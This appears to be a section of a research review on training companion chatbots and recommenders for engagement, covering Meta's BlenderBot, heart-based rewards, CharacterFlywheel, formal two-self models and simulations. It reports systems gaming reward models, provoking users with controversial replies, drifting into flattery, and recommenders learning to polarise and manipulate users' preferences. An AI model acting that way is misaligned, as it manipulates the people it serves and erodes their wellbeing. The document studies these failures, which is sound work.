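How a chatbot behaves depends heavily on which behaviour its developer rewards. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They had 3.1 million of its messages, along with users' responses, and trained several reward models on different labels. BlenderBot then generated twenty candidates for each reply, and each reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one.

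When the label was whether the user replied, the share of the chatbot's messages that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. When the label was whether the user's next message was joyful and at least five words long, the shares fell to 8.5% and 6%. Another language model classified the messages, and its classifications matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

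Human judges preferred replies chosen to elicit joy from users over BlenderBot's usual ones, but did not prefer replies chosen to get an answer. They most liked replies chosen to draw user messages of twenty words or more, though selecting for such long messages also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. Almost every signal led it to ask more questions, some of them off topic.

Rewarding joy may steer a chatbot towards cheerful answers and away from subjects such as grief or injustice. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could prevent serious conversations. A cheerful next message is also weak evidence of how someone's week is going.

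### Training on hearts

Meta tried a positive signal on its general assistant, Meta AI, using the heart that users can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to return. New users who gave hearts to a share of their first-day replies that was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who already like the assistant both give hearts and come back.

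The team trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. Across ten new versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. The model predicted users' reactions well but was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, with a separate reward model for each of the two goals. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship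 support and casual companionship.

The helpfulness score, however, fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the moderate version and 1.28 in the aggressive one. The rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions. Han and colleagues found that love and safety scores were negatively correlated, and noted that people tend not to reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which overstates the results for the aggressive version.

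The assistant also learned to say goodbye more, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2% and then 2.8%, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye repeatedly. This is a small example of over-optimisation, in which the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes because they accompanied satisfaction in the training data, even though they didn't make users satisfied.

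Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the reply that P[Love] scored higher reassured them that tough times pass and offered a list of resources. Rewarding hearts thus made Meta's assistant quicker to end a conversation, whereas rewarding replies made BlenderBot ask more questions. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* complained of companions that ended every turn with another question. Either habit can be good for users, since someone in distress may need to be asked what happened and someone who has talked until two in the morning may need the conversation to end.

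### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of training a companion for engagement. It covers the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built fifteen versions of the underlying model, starting from its own Llama 3.1. After the launch in July 2024, it released eight of them to the public, three to six weeks apart.

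Meta trained each version of the chatbot on data from the previous one. It sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model on the rankings. It also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether users would react with a heart or a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used the models' scores to select replies for the chatbot to imitate, and then applied reinforcement learning. In a live test, using recent rather than older conversations for reinforcement learning increased engagement depth by 10.6%.

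The annotators' rankings were the main reward. Nie and colleagues found user signals too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. For example, people tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it when they got an answer, so the model favoured long-winded answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, when both sides were exchanging pleasantries. The researchers compared the result to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Meta therefore used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

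### How Meta measured success

Meta tested each version for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old. It reported two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged:

breadth = (1/n) Σ (days user i engaged / days in the test)

Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all:

depth = Σ Sᵢ / number of users with Sᵢ > 0

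Here n is the number of users in the group, and Sᵢ is user i's total engagement over the week, apparently measured by the number of messages sent. Meta reported the percentage difference between the groups on each measure.

Suppose four people are tracked for a week. Ana chats every day and sends 140 messages, Ben chats on two days and sends 20, Cal chats on one day and sends 20, and Dee never opens the app. Breadth, the average share of days on which each person chats, is (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0)/4, or about 36%. Depth, the average number of messages per person who chats, is 180/3 = 60. If Cal also stops chatting, depth rises to 80 because the average no longer includes a light user, but breadth falls to about 32%, which is a good reason to report both.

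Suppose that Cal stays and only Ana writes more, sending 175 messages instead of 140. Depth rises by 19.4%, the same as the largest gain Meta reported. Such a gain could mean that everyone wrote about a fifth more, or that a few heavy users wrote far more. The published averages don't show which happened, but the difference matters a great deal for wellbeing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's win rate, user conversations | Reward model's win rate, internal conversations |
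|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper reports that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but its figures show a clear improvement in both only for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. Version 8 slightly reduced breadth, within the margin of error. Overall, the results still show that training a companion for engagement works and can produce large gains within weeks.

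Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they did not measure any wellbeing outcome, such as how users felt, whether they were lonely, or whether they thought the time well spent. The closest measure is a "positive sentiment" score, which rates the chatbot's messages, not the user's mood. Meta did screen for unsafe content, and it tracked faults such as repetition, needless refusals and a preachy tone. Because those checks look for bad replies, they cannot detect a bad habit that builds up over hundreds of acceptable ones.

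### What went wrong in version 12

The last two columns of the table show how often the reward model preferred a new version's replies to those of its predecessor. A score of 50% means no preference. On prompts from real users, version 12 scored 70.7%, the highest of any version. But in the live test its depth fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data, so its scores for them were unreliable. The warning sign was that version 12 won only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. The chatbot had become good at getting high scores from the reward model on one set of prompts without becoming more engaging in general.

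Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. According to the paper, later versions kept to this rule, but version 14 scored 68.1% on user conversations and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates was 27 points in version 12, which failed, and at most 11 in any other version, so it separates the failure from the successes better than the limit does. Any such rule is tentative because only one version clearly failed.

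A smaller experiment showed that a reward model isn't the only source of such problems. Meta removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that using emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and training amplified this tendency.

For version 12, Meta used the reward model's score as a proxy for engagement. It discovered that the proxy had failed because it measured engagement directly a few weeks later. If engagement diverged from users' wellbeing, nothing in this process would reveal it. Version 13, which raised engagement depth by 19.4%, would count as a success even if its users were neglecting their friends.

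MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that training on raw signals such as session length, number of turns or likes pushed its models towards replies that were controversial, "clickbait" or all alike. The company now collects these signals from annotators who use the live product as ordinary users would. It adjusts for differences in their habits, discards replies below a minimum quality, and stops training when the chatbot's output becomes less varied.

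### Memory and messages the bot sends first

The product around the model, most clearly its memory, also affects whether people return. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a study of CareCall, a public health check-in system, in which long-term memory made the system feel familiar and led people to disclose more about their health. Such disclosures can improve the help a user gets and make the companion harder to replace. Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters made by other users, introduced a feature called Lorebook in 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, Lorebook lets creators attach places and backstories to a character so that relevant knowledge carries across chats.

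Some companions also message users first. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on documents describing how Meta was training characters to send unprompted messages that mention earlier conversations and ask a question. A character could do this only if the user had sent at least five messages in the past fourteen days, and it had to stop if the user didn't answer. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. A spokesperson quoted in heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* said the feature would let people "continue to explore topics of interest".

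The limit of one message prevents pestering, but the five-message rule directs the feature at people who have already used the chatbot, some of whom may have stopped on purpose. Feed notifications usually announce something another person has done, whereas a companion's message reports no outside event and comes in the voice of someone the user may be fond of.

Images can have a similar effect. When Meta let its characters send images on request, breadth rose by 1.7%. The next version, whose characters could also send images without being asked, added another 2.1%, along with other improvements.

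### Which signals carry over from feeds

Companion chatbots and recommender systems use many of the same measures of user behaviour, including session length, reactions and return visits. Pinterest, for example, judges changes to its feed by immediate actions such as saving an image, by total time spent, and by the number of people active each day, week and month, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

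Some of the signals that chatbots collect are new, or mean something different than they do in a feed. A heart in a feed usually goes to a person's post, but in a chat it goes to the chatbot and may only be polite. The button for a different reply has no close equivalent in a feed, and a user who presses it can be annoyed or deeply absorbed. Chai treated pressing it as a sign of failure, but MiniMax found that people press it most at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want the moment to be perfect.

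The biggest difference between feeds and companions is that companion users may write that they are upset, which a feed's developers would have to infer from signals such as a pause. Developers could therefore use chat logs, if users agreed, to build much better measures of wellbeing than viewing logs allow. So far, the documented systems mostly record only whether the user sent another message, how long they stayed, or which emoji they tapped.

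Companion training is also less personal in one respect. Unlike X's ranking model, the reward models in CharacterFlywheel use only the character's description and the conversation so far, so they learn what tends to engage people in general. Personalisation comes from the conversation and the chatbot's memory.

Meta's training improves only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so it doesn't directly reward the chatbot for building a habit that would increase engagement a month later. This weakens the incentive to shift users' preferences that Carroll and colleagues found in systems trained on long-run engagement. Some incentive remains because Meta also judges whole versions of the chatbot by a week of use. A version that happened to make people more reliant on it would tend to do better in that test, even though nobody had trained it to do so.

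Other developers try to strengthen users' emotional attachment to the chatbot. Recommender engineers also seek loyalty, but they seldom have to make people fond of the software itself. MiniMax noticed that conversations dropped off sharply after about twenty turns, and concluded that novelty attracts users but that they stay for a stable emotional connection. It says it works to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" while adding new stimuli. In its tests, it also penalises replies that lack a "hook" inviting an answer.

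### What a one-week test misses

A week is long enough to detect that people are sending more messages, but attachment can take months to form. In Chai's thirty-day test, the difference in retention between users with and without a reward model kept growing throughout, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. Meta's one-week figures may therefore understate how much a new version changes people's use in the long run.

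The tests could also mislead in the other direction. MiniMax found that when it replaced a model, long-term users often felt that a familiar character had changed, and some complained publicly or switched back, even when the company considered the new model better. A test run a week after such a change partly measures users' dislike of losing the old character. To avoid this, MiniMax built a way to test only on characters new to the user, but those tests exclude the established relationships in which dependence is most likely.

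Users' mood does not always change in line with their usage. *Beyond Her* (2026), which followed users of role-play companions over time, found that conversations could bring short-term relief while masking a longer-term decline. A survey at the end of a one-week test might detect only the relief.

A longer test with better questions would still compare one companion with another, so it would not detect an effect that both had equally, such as people phoning their family less because they had a chatbot to talk to.

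## Formal models of when engagement and welfare diverge

A mathematical model can cover effects on users that company tests leave out, because the modeller specifies what the user values and then works out what happens when a company sees only the user's behaviour.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue by comparing the value of doing so with that of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how long the impulsive self is likely to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's interests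 as the user's welfare.

The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it can't observe happiness, so it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users.

Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth if the user spent it elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
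- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the two parts gives

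session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

The table compares three feeds, using invented numbers with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 items | 9 |

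Both changes lengthen sessions by 80%, so an A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both, even though one nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other cuts it by four-fifths.

If the company makes the second feed even more moreish, sessions reach ten items when p is about 0.83, and welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

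Moreish content may also be better. Suppose v = 2 + p. Increasing p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from five items to six and raises welfare from 5 to 6.5. At p = 0.9, the session lasts 14 items, but welfare is only 0.5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only over the first part of this range.

Content can also hold people longer by taking more time to give them what they came for. A long series of repair videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have been enough. In the model, cutting v from 2 to 1.3 while raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session from five items to ten and lowers welfare from 5 to 3, even though the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish, or longer-lasting but less valuable per item.

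Autoplay raises p, while a suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Offering more videos improves the choice but also makes it likelier that one of them will tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of doing so, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will. The number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also found an exception.

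A company could detect moreishness by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the second feed in the table would say five items, after watching nine. Another sign of moreishness is that satisfaction rises with session length and then falls.

In this model, the app makes nobody worse off, because the reflective self correctly predicts the downsides of opening it. Real people may underestimate those downsides, and researchers have documented self-control problems with social media.

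### Losses without temptation

Engagement can diverge from welfare even when users have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows two items on each visit. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but far more to a few enthusiasts. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, niche items are worth 99 to that person. Users choose whichever item appeals most at the time, or neither.

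Under the standard choice formula that Besbes and colleagues use, a user offered two popular items takes one 84% of the time. If the company replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure drops to 76% for most users and rises to almost 100% for the niche's enthusiasts. That rise greatly understates how much the enthusiasts gain, because a click counts the same however much the person enjoys what follows. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the company therefore maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone, so it never discovers who the enthusiasts are.

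Besbes and colleagues propose that the service start with one item of each type and drop the niche one if the user's choices suggest they are not an enthusiast. For a company that values each visit at 99% of the one before, this policy would reduce engagement by 0.12% and raise the average value to users by 53%. The reduction would be 10.6% for a company that cared only about the current visit.

These figures come from the limiting case in which enthusiasts are extremely rare and extremely keen. These enthusiasts get the whole gain, while everyone else has to reject a few niche items first. Simulations with less extreme tastes, in which the company knew nothing about users in advance, still produced a large gain in value for a small loss of engagement in many settings.

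### Creators who compete for engagement

Both of these models treat the available content as fixed, but creators adapt to what a feed rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as misleading headlines. Quality and tricks both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and ignore content worth less to them than their alternatives.

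Suppose a video's worth to a viewer, compared with doing something else, is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks. A video with a quality of 3 and tricks of 1 is worth 3. Its creator can gain engagement by adding tricks, and the viewer will tolerate them until they reach 4, when the video is worth no more than doing something else. A creator who stops earlier may lose the recommendation to one who doesn't. If the feed picked videos at random, creators would gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they would make the plainest videos possible, each worth 1. This example illustrates Immorlica and colleagues' proof that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

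Creators in the model need quality to make their tricks tolerable, so better content also tends to contain more clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in Twitter data. In the model, making tricks harder for creators to use can also lower the average quality of what people watch, perhaps because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

Ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement once creators have adapted. But a company would first need to measure quality, which it often can't do from user behaviour.

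### What it costs to steer a feed

Users can influence a feed by refusing items they don't want it to learn from. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. The model divides the user into a reflective self, which decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive self, which determines how long the user stays with it.

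Suppose that gossip holds someone for ten minutes and science for five, although they value science more. To make science the more engaging choice for the algorithm, they must accept gossip less than half the time. Each refusal costs them whatever they would have got from the gossip. If enough other users prefer gossip, the algorithm will show it by default, and resisting pays only for a user who looks ahead by more than this number of interactions:

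value of science / (value of science − value of gossip)

If science is worth 10 and gossip 8, the threshold is five interactions, and it rises to ten if gossip is worth 9. The formula implies that mildly disappointing content is harder to escape than bad content, because with each refusal the user gives up nearly as much as they hope to gain later. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts everything and gets the feed that suits the company.

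A dislike button that takes little effort to press makes steering easier. In the example with values of 10 and 8, if pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 1, the threshold falls from five interactions to 3.5. But Shirali assumes that the algorithm makes full use of the signal, and Mozilla's study suggests that YouTube's does not.

Shirali also applies the model to a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong conversations but delay progress. A user who wanted to be challenged would have to end conversations when the chatbot comforts them, often enough to change how it replies, and might have to do so when they most want comfort.

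Users sometimes coordinate to change what a feed recommends. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models people with mainstream tastes who deliberately engage with niche content so that the system learns to recommend it to those who would like it. This can help the minority who like niche content without making anyone's recommendations worse. It also creates extra engagement, so a company that profits from engagement benefits too.

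### When the system changes the user

In all these models the user's tastes stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the user's evaluation of an event as R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the system's action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ is the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change θ as well as the situation, and the same action may please a person in one state of mind and dismay them in another.

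This gives preference shift a precise meaning. A system influences a user if θ is likely to develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the user.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy videos, even if he were to come to believe in the theories. If he did become a believer, he would want to see them all the time. The first conspiracy video scores −100 with Bob but converts him, and each later one scores +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a positive total by the third video. The goal of satisfying Bob's preferences is ambiguous because each version of Bob has clear preferences, but no policy is best for both.

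Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The user at the end | Justifies any influence that the user ends up approving of |
| The user at the start | Can lock in preferences that the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop in better ways, and can still reward influence |
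| The user at each moment, provided that the system has not influenced them | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The user's reaction to the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Requires someone to choose, and can still reward influence |
| Every possible version of the user, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often allows only inaction |

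Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first option, because they count each click as it happens. Judging by the user's starting preferences can entrench a problem, though it may look safer. A therapy chatbot that learned what to say from a client who currently endorses unhealthy thoughts might go on encouraging them, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. This approach can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

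They proposed the last option in the table themselves. It permits influence that would benefit every version of the user, as some teaching might. In Bob's case, it permits no influence.

Shortening the period over which a system plans is only a partial remedy. Some influence on users takes time to work, so a system that plans only a few steps ahead has less incentive to use it. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. A system optimised only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the later loss of trust. By the same reasoning, Meta's practice of training its characters on one reply at a time does not stop them from learning flattery that works immediately.

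The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues observe that people often help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose preferences count.

### Preferences within a relationship

Kirk and colleagues point out that a relationship with an AI system can change both what a user wants and how they judge what they get. Someone who feels indebted to a companion, or wants to please it, may rate it more highly without benefiting more from it. A developer who relies on those ratings is then using an unreliable measure of how well the system meets wants that are also changing.

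"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" argues that designers should judge an AI system by its effects on a person over the course of a relationship. This means weighing conflicts between the user's own interests. A companion can give someone what they want now or push them towards what will help later. It can help them make decisions, but at some point the decisions may no longer be their own. Its company can relieve loneliness but also reduce the time and patience they have for other people.

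Suppose a shy man starts talking to an AI companion to prepare for dating, and after six months prefers to stay at home with it. The companion has failed by his original preferences but succeeded by his present ones. Kirk and colleagues offer no formula for settling such cases, but they call for theories of when AI actions causally influence people, and for studies of real relationships over time, since much of the existing evidence comes from single sessions.

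### The case for trusting behaviour

People usually know more about their own lives than a company or researcher does, which is a good reason to take their choices seriously. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the most engaging feed is close to the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all items are worth about the same. A collection of short music lessons might meet both conditions. The argument fails when some content is much more tempting or valuable than the rest. In the example of popular and niche items, differences in value were enough to make it fail.

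Dissatisfied users can also leave, which protects them if they recognise that the product is bad for them, decide deliberately whether to return, and have something better to do. Those conditions do not always hold. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a post shared through another service can draw people in before they have decided whether to visit. Even when users are free to leave, as in the two-self model and the model of competing creators, optimisation can reduce their benefit until staying is barely worthwhile.

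Companies that want customers to return next year have some reason to treat them well. Netflix's engineers made this argument about subscriptions, and planning further ahead removes the incentive for clickbait when clickbait destroys trust. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that companies that rank by engagement may lose users to competitors in the long run. Companies can also watch for sessions growing longer while fewer people visit, an early sign that the product has probably become more moreish.

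The need to retain users restrains a company only if harm drives people away, and does so soon enough for the company to connect the departures with their cause. In the calculations by Besbes and colleagues, patience meant that treating users better reduced engagement very little, but the worse feed still produced slightly more. Retention also doesn't protect against preference shift, since users whose preferences have changed may happily return.

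### Why leaving a companion may be harder

The value of leaving a companion may fall as the user's attachment grows. De Freitas argues that companions appeal to people's wish to care for others as well as their need for attachment, so when an app simulates distress at parting, leaving becomes harder for both reasons. Competing services may offer users little help. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user who could have recreated a companion on another service but felt that it would not be the same one.

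The alternatives to the companion may also get worse. Kirk and colleagues warn of a cycle in which lonely people become attached to an AI system and then rely on it at the expense of human relationships. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes how the ordinary friction of those relationships can become harder to bear, which pushes people further towards the chatbot.

These sources do not apply this to the two-self model, so the following example is an inference. Suppose the moreish feed in the earlier table is a companion, with messages instead of videos, and W is the value of spending the time with friends. At first W is 1, conversations last nine messages, and the user's welfare is 1. Then the friendships lapse and W falls to 0.5. The conversations are the same, but the formula now puts welfare at 5.5 because it measures the companion's benefit against worse alternatives. The company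 could also make the companion more moreish, because the user would now give it up only when conversations averaged more than 20 messages, instead of ten.

Distress at separation would have a similar effect. If W is still 1 but a day without the companion lowers the user's welfare by 3, they will keep returning until welfare falls to −3, when conversations last 13 messages. Stopping would not make such a user better off, even though they would have been better off if they had never started.

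In these cases, continued use is weak evidence that users are satisfied. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to seek a relationship made users sadder when conversations ended, even as the quality of the relationship declined. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted slightly lower wellbeing later, although its data cannot rule out other causes.

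Companion users can at least say what they want. Telling the system "Stop agreeing with me" signals a preference and takes much less effort than walking away from one comforting reply after another. But this helps only if the system acts on the request, and a developer that trains on message counts has little reason to make sure it does.

Attachment need not make the alternatives worse. People also become attached to friends and therapists, and a companion that helps a shy person make friends would raise W. That user would find it easier to leave, so the company would have to offer more to keep them.

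## Simulations and training experiments with users who can be influenced

A formal model can prove that an objective rewards changing people, but not that an algorithm would learn to do it. To test whether one would, researchers have trained recommenders and chatbots on simulated users whose tastes or reactions depend on what the system does.

### Why the horizon matters

A system's horizon is how far into the future it counts rewards. Suppose a viewer clicks on cooking lessons 40% of the time and on videos of quarrels 20% of the time. Seeing one quarrel makes them want to see more, and from then on they click on quarrels 70% of the time. A feed trained only on the next click shows a lesson at every visit and gets an average of four clicks in ten visits. A feed trained on all ten visits does better by showing quarrels, which get an average of 6.5 clicks, 0.2 on the first visit and 6.3 on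 the other nine.

The first quarrel loses 0.2 of a click now and adds 0.3 of a click to every later visit. If the visits continue indefinitely, the later gains outweigh the loss whenever γ, the weight on later rewards, is above 0.4.

A short horizon removes the incentive to change the viewer, but the viewer may change anyway. If they had clicked on quarrels 45% of the time to begin with, the short-horizon feed would have shown them one and given them a taste for quarrels. This change would have been accidental, because the feed would have shown one even to a viewer whose tastes never changed.

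### Recommenders that changed their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender graded on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting them better or by making its users more predictable. It might make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a short horizon prevents this, using a game in which one move loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next turn. An algorithm that maximises only immediate reward should avoid that move, and simple learning algorithms almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make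 the move, although each copy still learned only from immediate rewards. Copies that happened to make the move scored better, so they were more likely to be duplicated.

In a simulated news service, seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and people who disliked the top article came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders improved the accuracy of predictions faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those produced by selection caused more change than equally accurate ones produced without it. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changing anyone. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

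Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied an algorithm that plans ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. An algorithm exploits user tampering if it would make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect what people want.

The simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users keener on their own side, an effect loosely based on research into social media users.

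The algorithm learned a strategy with three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter, it showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which polarised them. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse to right-wing users and did not use the strategy on the centrist. It also used the strategy on partisan users who were not in its training.

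A crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the most popular source got about as many clicks. Manipulation therefore brought little extra engagement, but the algorithm learned to manipulate users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They acknowledge that the simulation was highly abstract and can't show how tampering would appear in a real service.

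In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues compared short and long horizons. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Some tastes also made users' choices less random, which gave the recommender an incentive to steer users towards those tastes.

Carroll and colleagues measured unwanted influence by asking how well the chosen items would have suited the same users if their tastes had developed differently. One comparison used the users' original tastes, and another used the "natural" tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

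| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the most engagement, but it showed people things that their original selves would, on balance, not have wanted. The short-horizon system pushed users in the same direction, though less far. The penalised system did well in the last two columns because Carroll and colleagues had trained it on those measures. The more informative result is that its engagement was 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system and 7.5% below that of the short-horizon one.

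A real company cannot observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly, but it could greatly overestimate their scores. It estimated one unpenalised system's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results don't show how often it is rewarded in practice.

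### Pairing engagement with restraint

A recommender can also encourage compulsive use without planning ahead, if the user forms habits. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users with two ways of valuing an action:

value = β × (value by planning) + (1 − β) × (value by habit)

Users with a low β acted mostly on habit. At each step, users could do something good for their wellbeing, wait, or use social media. A short session had a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which could have harmful after-effects.

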